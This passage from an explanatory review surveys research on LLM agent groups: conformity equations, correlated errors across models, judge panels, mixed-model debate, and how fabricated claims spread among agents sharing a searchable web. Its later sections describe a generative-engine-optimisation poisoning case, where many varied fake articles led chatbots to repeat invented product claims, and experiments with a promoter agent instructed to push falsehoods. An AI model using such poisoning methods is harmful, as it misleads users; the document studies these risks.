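One possible explanation is that agents follow a majority more than in proportion to its size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* measured this by telling agents what everyone else in their group thought and asking them to choose between two opinions. The probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

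P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the first opinion's lead (its share of the group minus the other's), β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own bias. If β = 2, h = 0 and 60% of a large group holds the first opinion, then m = 0.2 and each agent chooses that opinion with probability 0.69, compared with 0.60 if it copied a random member. If all agents update at once, the majority grows to 69%, then 82%, and eventually about 98%.

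This is only a possible explanation for the results of Fadel and colleagues, because their agents read arguments rather than a count of opinions. But *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) reports a similar overshoot, in which neutral Llama 3.2 agents moved towards persistently biased agents faster and further than the Friedkin-Johnsen equation predicted.

### Three remedies and a delay of one round

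Fadel and colleagues then tried three ways of prompting the agents to keep their differences.

*Private Anchor* has each agent write a private reply as well as a public one. The prompt for the public reply includes a self-trust figure between 75% and 95% and tells the agent to rely on its own view. The figure is set to 95% when several neighbours appear to have just followed the group in the same direction.

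*Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate* removes names, merges near-identical arguments and brings back recent arguments from a side that has almost disappeared. Each agent answers twice, reading a different side first each time, and changes its stance only if both answers move in the same direction. An agent that has held the same non-neutral stance for two rounds must also respond to a devil's advocate.

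*Role-Grounding Reasoning* makes each agent begin with an observation specific to its role and tells it that agreement is not a reason.

| | Final variance | Runs with more variance than without a remedy | Average round by which variance had halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.113 | – | 2.84 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 0.179 | 65 of 108 | 3.88 |
| Order-Balanced Debate | 0.226 | 84 of 108 | 3.95 |
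| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 74 of 108 | 3.64 |

All three remedies helped, but they delayed the collapse by only about one round. Variance still halved by round ten in at least 84 of the 108 runs with each remedy, compared with 105 without one. Even the best remedy left less variance than the solo runs had (0.324).

Order-Balanced Debate did the most to prevent one-sided endings. None of its runs ended in full consensus, compared with 21 without a remedy, and only five ended with one side empty, compared with 32. However, it uses the scoring model to decide which changes of stance to allow, and the same model measures the result. It may also preserve diversity by making agents harder to persuade, even with good arguments.

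Role-Grounding Reasoning restored the agents' personas without reliably restoring their disagreements. The classifier now identified an agent's role 74% of the time, but the runs in which roles became most recognisable did not clearly keep more variance in opinion.

### When each side hears mainly itself

Agents in both communities of that experiment heard from both sides, because the communities were unrelated to opinion. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, instead linked agents according to their opinions. Their 100 agents discussed whether a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. At the start, some strongly agreed that it does and the rest strongly disagreed.

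The networks varied in homophily, the tendency to link to similar agents, from 0 (links only to the other side) to 1 (links only to one's own side). In each of 100 rounds, every agent heard an argument from a random neighbour. Agents that accepted the argument moved one step towards the neighbour's opinion on a seven-point scale, those that rejected it moved one step away, and those that ignored it kept their opinion.

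Agents running on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) usually drifted towards agreement. With two equal sides, they did so at every homophily level up to 0.75, though more slowly when fewer links connected the sides. Only complete homophily slowed the drift enough for several opinions, including both extremes, to coexist at the end.

Agents running on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 hardly changed their opinions in any network, as if they were all fully stubborn. They changed more when Cau and colleagues told each agent how opinions were distributed among its neighbours. When the two sides were equal in size and had many links between them, the agents converged towards agreement, but both extremes survived at homophily 0.75 and above. When 90% of the agents started out disagreeing, that majority kept its opinion at homophily 0.25 and above.

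DeGroot's equation predicts consensus whenever the two sides remain connected, so it fails for Gemma without this information. It also fails for Llama when 90 agents start out disagreeing, 10 agree, and every link joins an agent on one side to an agent on the other. The 10 then have as many links in total as the 90. If each agent splits its attention equally among its neighbours, the two sides have equal influence and the consensus should be neutral. Instead, the Llama agents went past neutral, and "agree" became the most common opinion. The position of the 10 in the network can explain why they moved the 90 but not why the group went past neutral, which might be due to a tendency of the model to accept positive statements.

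The experiment used one topic and one network for each level of homophily, and the rule that rejection pushes opinions apart may have helped to preserve disagreement. It still shows that separating the two sides can preserve a variety of opinions among agents running the same model, but the amount of separation needed depends on the model and on what the agents know about their neighbours.

### How the number of copies changes the answer

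If personas fade, a group of 25 characters comes to resemble 25 copies of one model. Flint and colleagues studied such copies without personas. They repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each agent chose one of two words, gaining 100 points if the words matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. To simulate very large groups, the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

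GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of its copies increasingly settled on "African" as they grew:

| Number of agents | Share of groups settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Interaction created a bias that the individual model did not have. In other cases it magnified or overturned an existing preference. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

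In a small group, a few chance matches can fill every agent's memory with the same word. These accidents cancel out in a large group, where a slight asymmetry in how the model responds to its memories decides the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few combinations, such as "old" and "young" in large Llama groups, did not reliably reach agreement.

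Testing one copy of a model therefore poorly predicts what many copies will do. When choosing between "her" and "his", the four models tested had nearly the same individual tendencies, but groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his".

The game rewards matching, so an agent can choose a word without believing anything. But even without such a reward, groups can settle on a position their model does not prefer. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) consistently favoured gender self-identification over biological sex classification when they started evenly split. When 90% of the copies started in favour of biological sex classification, nearly every group kept that position. On energy, groups of the same model always moved towards favouring renewables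 over fossil fuels, whatever the starting majority.

### From opinions to false claims

In these experiments, agents running on the same model lose the independence that would make their agreement good evidence. Most of the questions have no correct answer, so the experiments cannot show that a group has accepted a falsehood.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) repeated the solo comparison on questions with known answers. Three copies of one model (Qwen3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B), without personas, either debated or reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. After three rounds, the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than after reconsidering alone.

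Compared with a majority vote on the agents' first answers, debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point for two of the models and had no clear effect for the third. It also removed dissent. When agents began split two to one and ended unanimous, they adopted the original majority's answer 73–83% of the time.

Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent voters the three agents were equivalent to, using the formula 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. The formula gives three if the agents are independent and one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions that had initially divided them, the agents were equivalent to 1.02–1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70–2.10 when they reconsidered alone.

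Personas would be a useful safeguard if they made agents err on different questions. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested this in debates among three agents, using 23 open-weight models. Compared with debate without personas, three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on school maths, academic and common-sense questions. Very different personas recovered part of the loss but did not make agents disagree more in the first round. Many of the personas were deliberately odd, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, so ordinary professional roles might do less harm.

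Ordinary roles may not produce much disagreement either. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, gave 48 copies of Llama 3.1 (8 billion) random roles, such as physician or mathematician, and had them judge true and false statements about medicines. In 65% of runs, all 48 agents agreed before hearing from anyone else. The roles made agents waver more during the discussion but had no significant effect on how much consensus changed. The experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it does not show how often the agents agreed on something false.

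A persona with a different task may help more than one with a different profession. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all running on GPT-5.5 Chat, judge whether a text supported a claim. The advocate and the expert made largely the same mistakes, with an error correlation of 0.86 on a scale where 1 means identical mistakes. The sceptic's errors were less correlated with the advocate's, at 0.52 overall and 0.29 on one set of Wikipedia claims. But the panel decided by majority, so the advocate and the expert could outvote the sceptic.

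Rewriting the prompts did not remove the shared errors. The panel got 49 of the 120 test items wrong every time, with the original prompts and with all seven alternatives. In 40 of these, it rejected a claim that the text supported. Its most persistent weakness was therefore excessive doubt, which a more suspicious persona would not have fixed.

The choice of persona can still matter for factual claims. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) passed news items along chains of 30 agents that all had the same persona. Religious leaders, lifestyle influencers and politically aligned personas tended to distort the facts, while medical experts and investigative journalists preserved them. Assigning careful roles may therefore protect a group more than assigning varied ones. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) compared persona diversity with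 model diversity in debates and found that using different models accounted for most of the improvement, while personas added a little.

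## Groups that mix different language models

Agents that run on the same model share its errors, even when they have different personas. Running them on different models could remove this weakness, but only if the models make different mistakes.

### How often two models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

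Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. On HELM, a shared developer added only about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. On the other leaderboard, a shared developer added 7 points and a shared base architecture added 8. Pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 5 points more often there.

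A shared developer matters because companies reuse data, training methods and whole models. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of them apparently an image-reading version of the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. The effect of accuracy is harder to explain. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging even when they differ on the surface. The questions may also contribute, since strong models mostly miss hard ones, where one wrong option may be especially plausible. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error.

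More recent models show the same tendency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This may not be directly comparable with the 60% on HELM, because Kim and colleagues compared models in pairs, while the 87% seems to describe all the models that failed a question.

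A majority vote of the 15 models scored 0.843. The models averaged 0.746 individually, and only four beat the vote. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true when the vote is compared with the best model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was often wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

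How similar two models' answers were depended more on their ability than on their developer. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Picking one strong model from each company may therefore produce a less varied group than expected.

### What nine votes are worth

The formula that Batra and colleagues used to convert three correlated agents into an equivalent number of independent voters extends to groups of any size. Suppose that n models have equally variable errors and that the errors of every pair have correlation r. If σ² is the variance of one model's error, the sum of all n errors has n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

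(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

Independent errors would give σ²/n, so the group is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. For nine models with r = 0.5, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 9/5 = 1.8.

| Correlation r | 3 models | 9 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.46 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

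The limit is 1/r, so with r = 0.5 a thousand models would count for less than two independent ones. This is why Golub and Jackson's theorem about large groups requires independent errors.

Kohli (2026) applied the formula to a panel of model judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Developers often use such panels to grade other models' output, expecting judges from different companies to catch one another's mistakes. Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

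The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. However, an organisation can find its best model only by testing candidates on questions with known answers, which a vote doesn't require.

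Unanimous labels were also less reliable than they would have been from independent judges. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the sentence pairs, and that label was wrong for 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that the figure for independent judges of the same quality would have been 0.02%. The judges never exchanged messages, so different models can reach a false consensus without persuading one another.

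Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between companies and about 0.44 within them, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.59. Microsoft's Researcher pairs models from the same two families, with Claude reviewing GPT's drafts. A reviewer that looks up the draft's sources may catch errors that it would have made unaided. But if it relies on its own knowledge, it is likely to approve the mistakes it shares with the writer. Kim and colleagues observed this when they used one model's answers to grade another's, which overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader.

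Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but the comparison favours people because the annotators' majority defined the right answer. A third of the sentence pairs were among those that divided the annotators most, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings. Even so, on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

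### When every model fails at once

The formula uses only pairwise correlations, which cannot reveal how often a whole group is wrong together. Suppose that models A, B and C answer four yes-or-no questions and each gets two wrong:

| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

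In both groups, any two models share exactly one error in four questions, as independent models would on average. The correlation is therefore 0, and the formula gives three independent votes. Yet a majority vote gets three questions right in the first group and only one in the second. The first group has one unanimous error and the second has none, so a group can have at least one correct model on every question and still vote for the wrong answer on most of them.

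Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) that all 67 models tested got wrong. The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open-weight models. Voting cannot produce the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. Estimates of the joint failure rate based on correlations between pairs of models were only 2.1% to 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain because the number of joint failures is small.

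When Chen removed the answer options from 79 graduate-level science questions, every model tested failed on the same ten. With the options, at least one model answered each question correctly, partly because some model in a large pool is likely to guess right. Writing reports and messages is more like answering without options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often every agent in a mixed group would get the answer wrong.

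Chen also compared mixed votes with votes by a single model. Across all 455 possible trios drawn from 15 models, the majority vote on a hard set of academic questions was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. But when Chen used only six models of similar accuracy, between 0.74 and 0.865, votes by three different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than votes by three separate answers from the best model.

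The mixed group did better even though the single-model group used the strongest model, which is good evidence that variety itself can help. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model, so three votes were equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes in the mixed group and 1.2 in the single-model group. On mathematics problems, where different models' errors were more alike, the mixed group's gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

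### Two models facing the same false claim

An agent that reads about the Apollo-9 has to accept or reject a claim that someone else has made. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this situation with pairs of models. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between these errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

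p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and r = 0.36, both accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%, of them. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Leaving r at 0.36 but using models that each accept only 15% of false claims reduces it to 6.8%, so in this case a modest improvement in accuracy reduces shared errors more than a large increase in variety.

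Gorbett and colleagues measured both quantities in 15 open-weight models with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. They used simple classifiers, known as probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

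These measurements weaken the case for mixing language models in the rumour model. The earlier calculation found that mixing two language models cut the share of agents that accept a false claim from 35% to 29%, but it assumed that each tended to reject what the other accepted (a correlation of −0.64). If the two instead respond alike to about 70% of claims and oppositely to the rest (a correlation of 0.26), about 34% of agents accept a false claim, barely fewer than with one language model.

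### Chains in which each model revises the last

The models in these tests worked separately. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B revise one another's answers. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics, including vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent after the first read the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split the resulting 1,250 answers into individual claims and scored each claim by comparing it with reference facts and asking a language model to judge it. The hallucination score runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more false or unsupported content.

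In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, scored separately, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Of the individual claims followed from one agent to the next, the later agent corrected 35%, weakened 19%, left 21% as unsupported as before and made 7% worse. In about 15% of cases it deleted a claim or spoiled a correct one, which may explain why accuracy fell.

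These chains handled errors much better than the groups studied by Xie and colleagues, whose agents hardly ever dropped a planted error once they had adopted it. In the chains, each new agent had to write an improved answer, and the errors were ones the models had made naturally.

The improvement may not come from combining different models. The published averages by model and by position match only if GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went last in the three-agent chains. Llama's average score, for example, is identical to the third position's. If Llama writes fewer unsupported claims than the other models, the score would fall at the end of the chain even if revision had no effect.

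Jamshidi and colleagues also tested all six possible orders of the three models. The outcome depended strongly on which model went last:

| Last model | Final hallucination score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

Even when GPT-5.3 went last, the score was well below the roughly 0.42 it received for first answers, so reading the other models' drafts may have helped. Repeated revision by a single model gave a score of 0.371. That model seems to have been GPT-5.3, the weakest of the three by this measure, because the baseline without revision scored 0.418, almost exactly GPT-5.3's average. The experiment had no single-model chain whose ability matched the average of the mixed one, so it cannot separate the benefit of variety from that of adding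 models that hallucinate less.

### Siding with agents on the same model

A mixed group could also lose the benefit of variety if its agents trust others running on the same model more. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for this bias in groups of seven agents running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. The agents judged whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a set of 448 that the fact-checking site Snopes had assessed in the first half of 2025.

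Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence in it. A formula then updated the agent's verdict by taking a confidence-weighted vote of its own verdict and its neighbours', much like a yes-or-no version of DeGroot's rule. In the tests with mixed models, an agent's own verdict counted three times as much as a neighbour's when both were equally confident. Some of the conformity in this experiment therefore comes from the formula rather than the language models.

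In one arrangement, a central agent received verdicts from two branches, one running on the same model as the central agent and the other on a different model. In all six combinations tested, the central agent agreed more often with the branch that shared its model, by 7 to 13 percentage points. For example, a central GPT-3.5 agent agreed with 81% of the GPT-3.5 verdicts and 69% of the GPT-4o verdicts, although the GPT-4o branch was more accurate.

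Han and colleagues attribute this to agents being more receptive to reasoning that resembles their own. Correlated errors are a simpler explanation. Copies of one model often reach the same conclusion independently, and the outer agents gave their verdicts without seeing the central agent's. An experimenter could test for bias by showing an agent the same verdict and argument while changing only the model named as the source, or by comparing the central agent's verdicts with those it gives alone.

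The accuracy of the result depended largely on the central agent's model. With GPT-4o in the centre and GPT-3.5 in the other branch, the central agent's verdict was right 82% of the time, compared with 77% with the models swapped. A well-informed branch helps little if the agent that combines the answers gives it too little weight.

In another test, Han and colleagues used groups of seven agents that all read each other's messages, and varied how many ran on GPT-3.5 and how many on GPT-4o, from none to all seven. Mixed groups took longer to agree than single-model ones, which would make sense if their members began with more varied verdicts. Groups with a GPT-4o majority were more accurate, but this could simply reflect how many strong agents each group contained, because the test included no single-model group with the same average ability as a mixed group.

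Denser networks produced more errors that the agents held with high confidence, especially when agents gave less weight to their own verdicts. Han and colleagues demonstrated these "wrong-but-sure cascades" in groups running entirely on GPT-4o, so the result does not show how well a mixture of models would resist them. More links also raised average accuracy, although they made errors harder to detect from the agents' confidence. When agents gave their own verdicts the same weight as in the mixed tests, GPT-4o groups were right 79% of the time with two neighbours per agent and 85% with six.

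### Debates with mixed and single-model groups

In a debate, agents answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Comparing a mixed group with a single-model group can be misleading because the groups may differ in ability as well as variety. Suppose a group using model A scores 60%, a group using model B scores 80%, and a half-and-half mixture scores 75%. The mixture is 15 points better than the first group but 5 points worse than the second. The fairest simple comparison is with the average of the two single-model groups, 70%, which suggests that variety added 5 points.

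*PACE* (2026) makes this comparison for an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. In their mixed debates, each agent's turn went to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B with equal probability. Averaged over nine benchmarks, mixing beat the average of the two single-model versions in all four debate formats tested, and beat the better single-model version in three. Because the single-model control had equal average ability, the presence of a stronger model alone is unlikely to explain the gain over the average. It is less clear that a user should choose the mixture over the better model, since the better model was the right choice in the fourth format.

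*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) tested groups of three agents using smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the standard debate format, mixed groups scored 72.9% on one set of benchmarks and 61.9% on another. The best single-model groups scored 72.9% and 62.6%, and the worst scored 63.6% and 29.3%. Mixing therefore protected against a bad choice of model, but it offered no advantage to someone who already knew which model was best. The comparison did not include a single-model control group of equal average ability.

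*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that mixing models sharply lowered accuracy. On difficult arithmetic problems, debates between Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) reached the right answer 33.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for debates among Qwen agents alone. The comparison does not control for average ability, so a weaker partner could account for much of the loss. Accuracy followed a similar pattern when agents corrected their answers without debating, so debate is unlikely to be the main cause. Mixed groups were about as prone to conformity as single-model groups. The experiment covered only two combinations of models, with 100 questions per task and a single run.

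Ferreira and colleagues separated the effect of having several models from the effect of letting them talk. They formed 80 teams of three different open-weight models and had each team debate for three rounds. As a control, they took a majority vote over nine separate answers from the same three models, the same number of answers as in the debate. The vote was right 89.4% of the time and the debate 88.4%. Debate was again slightly less accurate when they repeated the test with different questions.

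The control used the same models as the teams, so it matches their ability exactly, but it tests the value of debate rather than variety. To test variety, Ferreira and colleagues compared teams made up of strong, middling and weak models. Accuracy fell steadily from 93.7% for all-strong teams to 75.6% for all-weak ones. Once the researchers accounted for members' strength, teams gained nothing from including more model families. The researchers did not compare each mixed team with a single-model group of equal average ability.

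Debate did overturn wrong initial majorities more often in mixed teams (63.7% of the time) than in single-model teams (42.9%). DeGroot averaging with equal weights would never overturn a majority of equally confident agents, so the agents must have been responding to something besides the number of votes. The mixed teams' advantage may partly reflect unequal ability, since a stronger model in the minority may have had a better argument. In ten mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed level through the fifth round.

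Further discussion can reduce the variety that made the first exchange useful. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared debate with voting among the same five models, each from a different family and with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On two creative tasks, debate raised the quality of the answers by 5 to 6 points out of 100 but lowered their measured diversity by about 4% on one task and 9% on the other. Since both methods used the same models, the loss came from the debate. It was much smaller than the loss of opinion diversity in Fadel and colleagues' single-model groups. The study had no single-model control of equal ability, and its tasks had no right answers.

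A mixed group may be most useful when one member is trying to mislead the rest. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) began with debates in which one agent was malicious and all the agents ran on models from the same family. Replacing one of the honest agents with an honest agent from another family improved the result in every setting. The malicious agent remained in the group, so its removal cannot explain the improvement. But the new agent may also be more capable than the one it replaced, which could explain the gain unless the comparison includes an equally capable replacement from the original family.

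## Fabricated claims in agent networks that share a searchable web

In the mixed groups discussed so far, a false claim came from a model's own mistake or from a malicious member. Agents that can search the web may also find the same false page independently. The DeGroot and Daley-Kendall models do not account for such a page, because in both, claims pass only between members of the group.

### How the Apollo-9 reached two chatbots

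Claims about the Apollo-9 wristband spread through pages of this kind. According to China Media Project (2026), an industry insider staged the demonstration for reporters from the state broadcaster CCTV. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. The insider bought Liqing GEO, a program for "generative engine optimisation", which means writing web pages so that AI assistants will pick them up. He typed in invented details, and the program produced more than a dozen articles, with fake user feedback and an industry rating. It then posted two of them through accounts prepared in advance. Two hours later, an AI model answered a question about the Apollo-9 by repeating the articles' claims.

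That question included the product's name. Over the next three days the insider posted 11 more articles, including fake expert reviews and testimonials, and two models then listed the Apollo-9 when he asked only for a smart health bracelet. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that this happened within hours of publication, but the more detailed account is probably more reliable.

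The insider said the articles had to be numerous and varied so that a model could check them against one another. Thirteen articles from one program then looked like agreement among reviewers, customers and analysts. The broadcast did not name the two models, as TechRepublic's *China Probe* notes, so it is unclear whether they came from different developers or used the same search index. Cheng reports that ByteDance said its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected, and that Alibaba said the same of the core reasoning of its Qwen model.

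### One promoter, five receivers and a search engine

The two chatbots answered a user and had no contact with each other. Yu and colleagues studied agents that also talk to each other, remember and publish. Each main group had six agents. One, the promoter, was instructed to argue for a false claim and never change its mind, which makes it a fully stubborn agent in DeGroot's terms. The other five, the receivers, were not instructed to favour either side.

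The simulated web at first held only real background pages, none of which mentioned the invented thing. In an opening round, the promoter searched these pages, sent its neighbours a message supporting the claim and published an article. Ten normal rounds followed, each with four steps:

1. **Search.** Every agent searched the web, using the claim itself as the query, and saw excerpts from the top three results.
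2. **Speak.** It read these, its neighbours' messages and its own notes. It then accepted the claim, rejected it or said that it was uncertain, with a reason of at most 30 words.
3. **Remember.** It rewrote its private notes, which could run to 300 words.
4. **Publish.** The promoter wrote another article, and so did every receiver that had accepted the claim. All agents could find these articles from the next round on.

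In one group running on GPT-5.5, the claim was that Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan in 2022. One receiver's first search returned the promoter's article and two pages about real Xiaomi bands. The receiver answered that it was uncertain because it had no independent evidence. In the next round, all three results were about the Rowan, one written by the promoter and two by receivers that had already accepted the claim. The receiver then accepted the claim and published its own article.

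A Claude Sonnet 5 agent made the same mistake about an invented Amazon division. It was uncertain at first because only one source mentioned the division, but a round later it wrote that "two independent sources now explicitly confirm Project Bindweed exists". Both sources were articles from members of its own group. DeGroot averaging is naive after the first round because it double counts in the same way.

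### 540 false claims

Yu and colleagues wrote 540 claims on subjects from commerce to mathematics. Each claim assigns an invented thing to a category, such as a made-up member to a real pop group, and has one of four plausibility levels. The last column of the table gives the share of receivers that accepted the claims by the final round, averaged over four Qwen3 models.

| Level | Claims | Example | Acceptance |
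|---|---|---|---|
| Highly plausible | 143 | Xiaomi released the Smart Band Rowan | 97.8% |
| Moderately plausible | 133 | Amazon has a drone research division called Project Bindweed | 96.0% |
| Implausible | 129 | An expedition's register lists a working computer from a layer 20,000 years old | 83.9% |
| Impossible | 135 | A 2024 paper identified the largest prime number | 82.4% |

Agents may have accepted so many impossible claims partly because of how the claims were worded. The last two examples describe what a register lists and what a paper says, so an agent could accept that the register or paper exists without believing its contents. Acceptance depended more on a claim's subject than on whether it was implausible or impossible. The Qwen3 models accepted 98.1% of claims about commerce and 72.4% of those about mathematics.

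All 540 claims are false, so a low acceptance rate could mean either that a model is good at spotting fakes or that it is slow to believe anything new. An agent that finds three articles about an ordinary new product, and none denying that it exists, would usually be right to believe them.

### Rejected alone, accepted in a group

Without messages, memory or search results, the ten models tested accepted between 0 and 9.1% of the claims. These rates are low partly because the researchers had dropped any claim that a small Qwen model accepted unaided. After ten rounds in a group, acceptance ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%.

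The groups used three network shapes: one in which every agent heard every other agent, a branching tree with the promoter at the root, and two communities with the promoter in one of them. All six agents in a group ran on the same model. The last column gives the unanimity rate, which is the share of claims that all five receivers accepted, averaged over the three shapes.

| Model | Alone | Fully connected | Tree | Two communities | Unanimity |
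|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 91.9% | 91.2% | 90.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2% | 91.6% | 88.8% | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 87.7% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 85.1% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 68.9% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 64.7% | 69.2% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
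| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 50.5% | 48.3% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 38.9% | 33.7% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 31.8% |

The network's shape changed final acceptance by at most 4.5 points for nine of the ten models, and by 13.5 points for Claude Opus 5. The shape probably mattered so little because all the agents searched the same web. In the two-community network, a receiver with no link to the promoter could still find the promoter's article in the first round. One Gemini agent found the article about the largest prime this way and rejected its claim, citing Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes.

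Claims seemed to settle later in fully connected groups than in divided ones, whereas DeGroot's equation predicts that disagreement fades faster in fully connected groups. In the Qwen3 groups, the last switch to acceptance came on average in round 5.07 when all agents were connected and in round 3.73 when they were split into two communities. However, this measure is not comparable with the halving time of disagreement, because it counts an agent that wavers and returns to acceptance as slow and leaves out claims for which no agent switched after the first round.

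### Why the receivers agreed

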